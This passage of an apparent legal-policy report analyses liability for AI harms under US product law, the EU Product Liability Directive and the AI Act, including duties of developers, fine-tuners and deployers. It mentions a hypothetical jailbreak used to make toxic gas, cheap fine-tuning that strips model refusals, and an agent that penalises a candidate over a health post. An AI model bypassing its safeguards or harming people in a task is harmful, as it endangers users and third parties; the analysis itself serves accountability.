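This distinction is useful for age checks but hard to apply to the model itself. If OpenAI trained a model to agree with users too readily, the fault is in the design, but it can hurt people only through what the model writes. A court that treated all written output as "ideas" would exempt most of what matters in a language model.

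Whether a chatbot is legally a product remains unsettled. OpenAI is again arguing that ChatGPT is not one, this time in three federal suits over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). A New Jersey bill would declare chatbots to be products and make their providers strictly liable, according to EPIC's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*.

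### Did the user cause the harm?

In its November 2025 answer to the Raine complaint, OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT. It cited its terms, which bar minors from using the chatbot without a parent's consent and forbid its use for self-harm. Such terms are weak evidence of a safe design, because a suicidal teenager is unlikely to obey them and OpenAI could easily foresee that. In general, American courts don't hold companies liable for unforeseeable misuse, but foreseeable misuse at most reduces the damages they pay.

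Causation is a more serious obstacle. Courts have traditionally treated suicide as the person's own act, which breaks the causal link between a company's fault and the death, although there are exceptions. A family must also persuade the jury that a safer chatbot would have made a difference. A transcript in which the chatbot discourages someone from telling their parents is stronger evidence of this than one in which it repeats encyclopedia facts.

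The Florida State cases also involve a third person, the gunman. OpenAI says it is not liable for the criminal use of factual information, could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). This argument is stronger if the questions looked ordinary, such as when a building is busiest. It is weaker if the conversation as a whole revealed a plan, because providers now have filters that check whole conversations.

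### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

European claimants will soon have fewer disputes over what counts as a product, because *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly includes software. The directive covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026, while the 1985 rules continue to govern earlier ones. DataGuidance's *EU* (2024) notes that, under Recital 13, the developer of an AI system should count as its manufacturer. The same recital excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book, so a provider could still argue that a harmful answer is only information.

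Under the Directive, a product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than EU or national law requires. The court considers all the circumstances, including the product's design, its reasonably foreseeable use and the needs of the people it is for. A chatbot for children therefore has to meet a higher standard than one for chemists. If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, as with a moderation tool, the court also considers any failure to do so. A better product on the market does not by itself make an older one defective.

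The Directive's test of foreseeable use is wider than the AI Act's test of intended purpose, which decides whether Article 9 applies. But the Directive compensates only for death, injury (including medically recognised harm to mental health), damaged property and lost data, so a person rejected by a biased recruitment tool can't use the Directive to claim lost wages.

Suppose a company launches a hosted chatbot in January 2027. In March someone publishes a jailbreak, and the company leaves it working for two months. A man uses the jailbreak to make a toxic gas that injures his neighbour. The neighbour can sue without ever having used the chatbot, and the company's terms of use cannot exclude its liability.

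If the neighbour shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as its filter tests, with protection for trade secrets. The court will presume a defect if the company fails to disclose that evidence, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if the product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. When the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the neighbour only has to show that a defect is likely for the court to presume one. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

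The company cannot argue that the weakness appeared only after launch, because it still controlled the software and could have updated it. The man's crime does not reduce the company's liability if a defect also caused the injury. The company's position is very different from OpenAI's in Florida. The neighbour still has to show a causal link between the defect and the gas, but the court will presume one if the injury is typical of the defect. The company might then rebut that presumption by proving that the man already had the same recipe from a library book.

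### Does following the AI Act protect a provider?

Complying with the AI Act helps, but it is not a complete defence. A court must take safety requirements into account, but a product can meet all of them and still be less safe than people are entitled to expect. The Directive excuses a company only if the defect is "due to" compliance with legal requirements, meaning that the law forced the company to build the product that way. The AI Act rarely does this, because it mostly leaves the choice of safeguards to the provider. New York's limit on chatbot memory comes closer to supporting this defence, because a company that obeyed it might miss a child's earlier warning signs.

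Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, writes that a breach of the Act's duties constitutes fault or defect. The Directive, however, creates only a presumption of defect, and only for certain breaches.

| What the provider failed to follow | Would a court presume a defect? |
|---|---|
| Article 5, ban on systems that produce intimate images | Probably, if the person shown suffers medically recognised psychological harm |
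| Article 9, risk management for high-risk systems | Probably, once the article applies, but only for the kinds of damage that the Directive covers |
| Article 55, mitigation of systemic risk | Uncertain, because the provider can argue that the duty protects society at large and not individual claimants |
| Code of Practice | Not for that reason alone, because the Code is voluntary |

The Code could still matter as evidence. A signatory can use its test results to show that its filter was as good as any available. But its Model Report must also describe the limitations of its safeguards, and a claimant could ask the court to order the company to disclose it. If the report states that the filter fails on long conversations, the company will struggle to argue that nobody could have known about the failure.

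Lawyers who respond to this by recommending less testing would be giving poor advice in Europe, because the Directive's defence for undiscoverable defects depends on the objective state of scientific knowledge, not on what the company knew. A company that never tested long conversations could not use that defence if other developers had already published reports of the problem.

American law treats compliance similarly. Under section 4 of the Restatement, a product that breaks an applicable safety rule is defective with respect to the risks the rule addresses. Obeying the rule is evidence that the product is safe, but a jury may still find it defective. A chatbot that displays a crisis hotline, as California requires, could still be defective if it then helps the user write a suicide note.

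## Who is responsible when a model is modified or released openly?

By the time an AI product harms somebody, several companies may have worked on it. Suppose a developer trains a model with 400 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text and publishes it for anyone to download. A second company fine-tunes the model on 50,000 old job applications. A third uses the fine-tuned model to build an agent that reads applications, looks up candidates online, emails them and draws up a shortlist. A supermarket chain uses the agent to hire cashiers.

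Each company controls a different part of the product, and the company that could prevent a harm often doesn't see it.

| Company | What the AI Act requires of it | What it can change | What harm it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Mitigate systemic risk (Article 55) | Training data, refusals, the decision to publish | Very little once others run their own copies |
| Fine-tuner | Usually only to help the agent's builder (Article 25) | The model's behaviour, including its refusals | Its own test results |
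| Agent's builder | Design out risks as far as feasible (Article 9) | Tools, permissions, filters | Whatever its customers report |
| Supermarket chain | Follow the instructions, supervise and monitor (Article 26) | Settings, and whether to use the agent at all | The shortlists, and complaints from applicants |

### When does fine-tuning make a company a provider?

Under Recital 97 of the Act, fine-tuning can turn a general-purpose model into a new one, but the Act doesn't specify how much fine-tuning that takes. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies somebody else's model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that used more than a third of the original model's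 training computation as an indication of such a change.

The developer's training took about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, so the threshold is:

*3.6 × 10^25 ÷ 3 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations*

Training a model of this size takes about 2.4 × 10^12 operations per token, so the second company would have to fine-tune it on 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. Its 50,000 job applications contain perhaps 50 million tokens. Training on them takes 1.2 × 10^20 operations, a hundred-thousandth of the threshold.

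If a modifier cannot know or estimate how much computation was used to train the original model, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. In this example, the first figure is equivalent to training on about 1.4 trillion tokens. A company that cannot estimate the computation used for a very large model therefore reaches the threshold sooner than one that knows the true figure.

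A company that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the new one does too, so the modifier must notify the Commission and meet Article 55 itself. The Commission said in 2025 that few modifications might currently reach the threshold, and described the criterion as "primarily forward-looking".

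The threshold never applies to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that any later fine-tuning by the developer, or on its behalf, is part of the same model's lifecycle, so the developer's existing duties continue. This could matter to customers who fine-tune a hosted model through an API and never hold its parameters. The Commission suggests that control over the parameters may be an important factor in deciding who made the modification, so these customers' fine-tuning could count as the developer's.

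### Small changes that weaken safeguards

The one-third criterion measures the compute used for a modification, which is a poor guide to how dangerous the modification is. In the *Deep Ignorance* experiments, under 30 million tokens of hostile fine-tuning defeated safeguards added after the main training. The same amount of fine-tuning on the 400-billion-parameter model would use less than one 160,000th of the threshold compute. The experiments used far smaller models, and safeguards on a large model might withstand more fine-tuning, but they would have to withstand more than 100,000 times as much before removing them reached the threshold.

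The second company may weaken the refusals without meaning to. If all 50,000 of its examples show the model doing as it was asked, the training rewards compliance, and the model may start to comply with some requests it used to refuse.

It is unclear whether the second company is then a provider. The Commission's underlying test includes a significant change in systemic risk, and removing a model's refusals could well be one, however little computation it takes. The one-third figure is only indicative, so the Commission could argue that it doesn't settle such a case. But the Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original training compute. A company that relied on that sentence could fairly object if the Commission later treated it as a provider. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*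 (2026) traces part of the difficulty to the Act itself, which never clearly defines a model and so leaves it ambiguous whether certain modified models are regulated.

In its guidelines, the Commission justifies the threshold partly on the ground that the original provider cannot reasonably foresee how such large modifications will change the systemic risk. This suggests that the provider can foresee the effects of smaller ones, and the Code of Practice calls for signatories to make their safeguards robust against fine-tuning. On this reading, the developer has to plan, before publishing the model, for others weakening its refusals, while a company that weakens them through a smaller modification has no obligations under Article 55.

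Without any further training, the agent's builder could let the model reason for longer or retry a task a hundred times, which may make it considerably more capable. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that no existing compute-threshold regime imposes obligations based on computation used after training. It also cites work by Pistillo and Villalobos on how developers can reach frontier capabilities while staying below a training threshold, for example by fine-tuning a smaller model or reusing parts of existing ones. The Commission has limited the scope for avoiding the threshold by reusing parts of models, because a company that combines existing models must count the computation behind all of them when it checks whether the result has systemic risk.

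### Taking over a system

The agent's builder is plainly a provider, because it developed the agent and sells it under its own name. Article 25 deals with companies that start from somebody else's finished system. Under the amended text, as Osborne Clarke sets it out, a company takes over the provider's duties if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on a high-risk system;
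- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of a system, including a general-purpose one, so that it becomes high-risk.

If the supermarket chain had instead licensed a general office agent and set it up to rank applicants, the chain would have become the provider of a high-risk system. The company that sold the agent would no longer be the provider of that particular system.

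The seller must still cooperate closely with the new provider. The July 2026 amendment specifies that this includes providing enough technical documentation to assess compliance, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. With that access, the supermarket chain could send paired CVs through the agent and measure whether it favours men. The results could show that the chain shouldn't use the model, although it still couldn't retrain it.

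The seller owes none of this help if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. The same kind of statement can keep a general-purpose system out of Article 9, so one well-drafted exclusion can free a company from both the design duty and the duty to help whoever modifies the system. This is defensible, since a seller that told its customers not to rank applicants shouldn't have to support the one that did. But the rule leaves all the duties with the company that knows least about the system and has no right to be told more. The applicants need someone competent to be responsible, and they had no say in this arrangement.

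Anyone who supplies a model or component for a high-risk system has a separate duty under Article 25(4). The supplier and the system's provider must agree in writing on the information, technical access and other assistance the provider will get, which must be enough for the provider to comply fully with the Act. The fine-tuner has this duty even though it is far below the one-third threshold. The developer has it too, because the exemption for free and open-source components expressly excludes general-purpose models.

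It is unclear how a developer is supposed to sign an agreement with a company that downloaded its model anonymously. The AI Office may recommend voluntary contract terms, but these work only if the two companies are in contact. In any case, a company building an agent on the model can't wait for the developer to get in touch. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) argues that a company integrating another's model has to obtain the documentation that Article 53 provides for and account for the model's known limitations in its own risk management.

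These rules follow the delayed timetable for high-risk systems, but one duty for agents already applies. Under the Commission's July 2026 transparency guidelines, summarised in Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), an agent must disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting. If the agent is reasonably likely to deal with people, its provider must design it to disclose this by default. The builder of the recruitment agent must therefore design it to state in its emails to candidates that it is an AI acting for the supermarket chain.

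### Who can see what an agent does?

Suppose the agent looks up a candidate and finds an old forum post about her depression. It marks her as unreliable and leaves her off the shortlist. She receives a polite rejection and never learns why.

Gardhouse and colleagues say the agent has violated "contextual integrity" because information that was appropriate in one setting has ended up in another. They identify a structural problem in how the Act deals with such harms. Developers of models with systemic risk have duties for as long as the model is in use, but they typically can't see harms that depend on a particular deployment. The companies closer to those harms have data governance duties, but these apply mostly before launch.

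The developer in this example could also argue that its duty doesn't cover the forum post, since one candidate's privacy is hardly a systemic risk. The agent's builder had to check the data it used to train and test the agent, but that data didn't include the post. The supermarket chain could see the most and had some of the most useful controls, such as the agent's permissions, yet Gardhouse and colleagues find its duties comparatively light.

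The supermarket chain's duties under Article 26 are light but not trivial. It must assign trained people to oversee the agent, keep the agent's logs for at least six months, and tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system on them. If the chain has reason to believe that the agent creates a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend its use and inform the agent's provider and the national authority. The article doesn't mention the model's developer, so the developer learns of a fault in the model only if the agent's provider or the authority passes the warning on.

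A developer that hosts the model is better placed to detect privacy violations, because the agent's requests run through its servers. It might see text about a candidate's depression, but not that she was rejected. It could examine the requests more closely, but reading job applicants' files to find privacy violations would also intrude on their privacy.

Tools involve still more companies. The agent found the post with a search service, and Gardhouse and colleagues point out that companies supplying such tools are often neither model providers nor system providers, so the Act governs them mainly through contracts. If the harm is serious enough to report, somebody also has to establish a causal link to the model or the system, which is difficult when the model, the search tool and the supermarket chain's settings all contributed.

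Gardhouse and colleagues suggest that the AI Office or another central body pool the information already collected under the Act. This would help most with faults in the model. If ten agents built on the same model all penalise applicants for old health problems, an office with all ten reports could see a pattern that no single customer can. A simpler fix for this particular harm is for the agent's builder to restrict searches to professional websites or switch them off by default, which requires nothing from the developer. The problem Gardhouse and colleagues describe is real, but it is worst for harms that only the developer can fix.

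### What open-weight developers are exempt from

The developer in the example published its model, and the Act exempts some open-weight developers from part of the paperwork. They need not prepare technical documentation for the authorities or for companies that build on the model, and those based outside the EU need not appoint a representative there. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data, because publishing a model reveals little about what went into it.

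The exemption has three conditions:

- The licence must let anyone access, use, modify and redistribute the model.
- The developer must not charge for any of this.
- The parameters must be public, along with information about the architecture and how to use the model.

The European Commission interprets the conditions for an open-source licence strictly. A licence limited to research doesn't qualify, and neither does one that requires a separate agreement above a certain number of users. A licence may include proportionate safety terms, such as a ban on uses that seriously endanger the public, though such a ban is only a term of use.

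These exemptions don't apply to models with systemic risk. The Commission justifies them on the grounds that open models support research and innovation, and that their openness already provides much of the transparency that the paperwork is for. Neither benefit makes a dangerous model safer, since a model can still explain how to grow a pathogen even if anyone can inspect its parameters. The 400-billion-parameter model is well above the compute threshold for systemic risk, so its developer has all the duties that apply to a comparable hosted model.

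The developer of an open model has fewer ways to mitigate risk, because whoever runs a copy can leave off the filters and monitoring. Its ability to recall the model is also limited. The Act defines recall, for systems, as getting the product back, taking it out of service or disabling it. The developer could take down its download page, which would prevent some new copies, but it couldn't reach the existing ones. The licence also lets their owners pass them on, even in modified form and under different terms.

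A developer outside the EU can avoid the duty by clearly and unequivocally excluding the EU market. Under the guidelines, a company that then builds the model into a system and sells it in the EU becomes the model's provider instead. If the model has systemic risk, a small firm that did this would owe Article 55 duties for a model it didn't train and can't retrain. Most firms would presumably choose another model, and the rule may be intended to have that effect.

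### Should developers answer for safeguards that others remove?

The argument for holding the original developer responsible starts from foreseeability. Developers know that people fine-tune open models to stop them refusing, and they can test how easily this works before release. Only the original developer can choose the original training data, which is the source of the most durable protection for a downloadable model. Gardhouse and colleagues similarly argue that developers have far more leverage over the misuse of agents than the companies using them, because developers decide when to release a capability and to whom. They also cite American experience with software, where suppliers have sometimes shifted risk management onto users who had little practical control.

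Another, more pragmatic argument for holding the developer responsible is that the person who strips the safeguards may be anonymous, abroad or penniless. In practice, there may be nobody else to hold responsible.

On the other hand, the person who removes a safeguard does so deliberately. Few people would blame a saw manufacturer if a customer removed the guard and someone was then hurt. AlgorithmWatch's policy brief on the nudification ban took this view of third parties who remove a model's protections, and the test in the ban itself is whether a system produces the material without significant technical modification. A developer also can't supervise strangers for years after publication. If it had to answer for everything they did, its only safe choice would be not to publish. Researchers would then lose models whose internals they can examine, and smaller companies would depend more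 on a few hosted services.

The saw comparison fails in one respect, because removing a guard makes only one saw dangerous, whereas a person who strips out a model's refusals can upload the result for everyone. Since one upload is enough, it hardly matters how many people might do this. It is therefore reasonable to expect more foresight from a developer than from a saw manufacturer, at least for harms on the scale of a biological attack. For lesser harms, the loss from discouraging open publication probably outweighs the benefit.

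The most defensible rule would make the developer responsible for the decision to publish the model, and make whoever strips its safeguards responsible for distributing the result. The developer would be judged by the attacks it could have foreseen and tested for at the time. The Code already comes close to this standard for developers, because it makes the required robustness depend on how the company releases the model. The AI Act has very little that covers those who distribute stripped models. Stripping safeguards takes so little computation that the distributor is unlikely to count as a provider, unless the Commission gives real weight to its own test of whether a change significantly affects systemic risk. The Commission could apply that test by comparing safety test results before and after the modification, which would identify small but dangerous changes without restricting harmless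 fine-tuning.

### ESM3 and the meaning of "general-purpose"

A developer can also escape Article 55 because the duty never applied to its model. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith et al., 2026) examines a model that works with proteins instead of words. A user gives ESM3 part of a protein's sequence, structure or function, and the model predicts the rest. This can help design drugs and vaccines, and it might also help design a pathogen that evades them.

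Qureshi and colleagues divide a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judge that ESM3 could make four of them easier. Their judgements are qualitative and based on the model's documentation, not experiments, and they acknowledge that other researchers doubt whether current biological tools add much to the real-world risk. ESM3's developer, EvolutionaryScale, offers the two larger versions only through an API with safety filtering, but the smallest, with 1.4 billion parameters, is free to download.

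Article 55 does not cover a model that isn't general-purpose, however dangerous it is. The Act leaves unclear whether ESM3 is general-purpose. Under Recital 98, models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision, should count as general, which favours including ESM3. However, the examples in Recital 99 are text, audio, images and video, which doesn't support including it. The Commission's guidelines lean towards excluding it. Their indicative criterion is that a model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and can generate language or turn text into images or video, and their examples of models out of scope include one that models physical systems.

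Qureshi and colleagues write that even the smallest version meets the compute part of this test, with 1.07 × 10^24 operations, but this is probably a mistake. The usual formula gives about 6.5 × 10^21 for 1.4 billion parameters and the 771 billion tokens they cite, so the higher figure more likely belongs to the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters. If so, the version that anyone can download fails the criterion on both compute and language.

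Under the guidelines, however, a model that misses the criterion can still count as general-purpose in exceptional cases, if it displays significant generality and competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks. The dispute is then about which tasks are distinct. A biologist would consider designing a new protein, predicting its shape and identifying its function to be different jobs, and a model that does all three is much less narrow than one that plays chess. A lawyer for the developer would reply that all three are protein science, and that the Act was meant to cover models more like chatbots, which can both draft a contract and explain photosynthesis.

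If ESM3 were general-purpose, the Commission could designate it as having systemic risk despite its low compute. The Act's criteria for designation mention biological sequences as a type of input. This is some evidence that legislators were thinking of biology, although the wording would apply equally to a language model that also takes gene sequences as input.

Qureshi and colleagues propose four remedies. The Commission could designate ESM3 under a broad reading of "general-purpose", or revise its guidelines so that a model general within one field qualifies. Legislators could amend the Act to let the Commission designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose. Or the EU could use other laws, such as its export controls on goods with both civilian and military uses, which don't currently list the parameters of biological models. They prefer designation with revised guidelines,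 which is the quickest route, but the guidelines aren't binding, and a developer could ask the Court of Justice to reject the broad reading. An amendment would be slower but much harder to challenge.

Neither remedy looks imminent. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), summarising a report on an internal Commission note, lists a review of the compute threshold among the year's priorities and the criteria for systemic risk among the work to set aside. A new compute threshold would not bring ESM3 under the rules, because the main obstacle to covering it is the definition of "general-purpose". Either remedy would also come too late for the copies of the smallest version that people have already downloaded.
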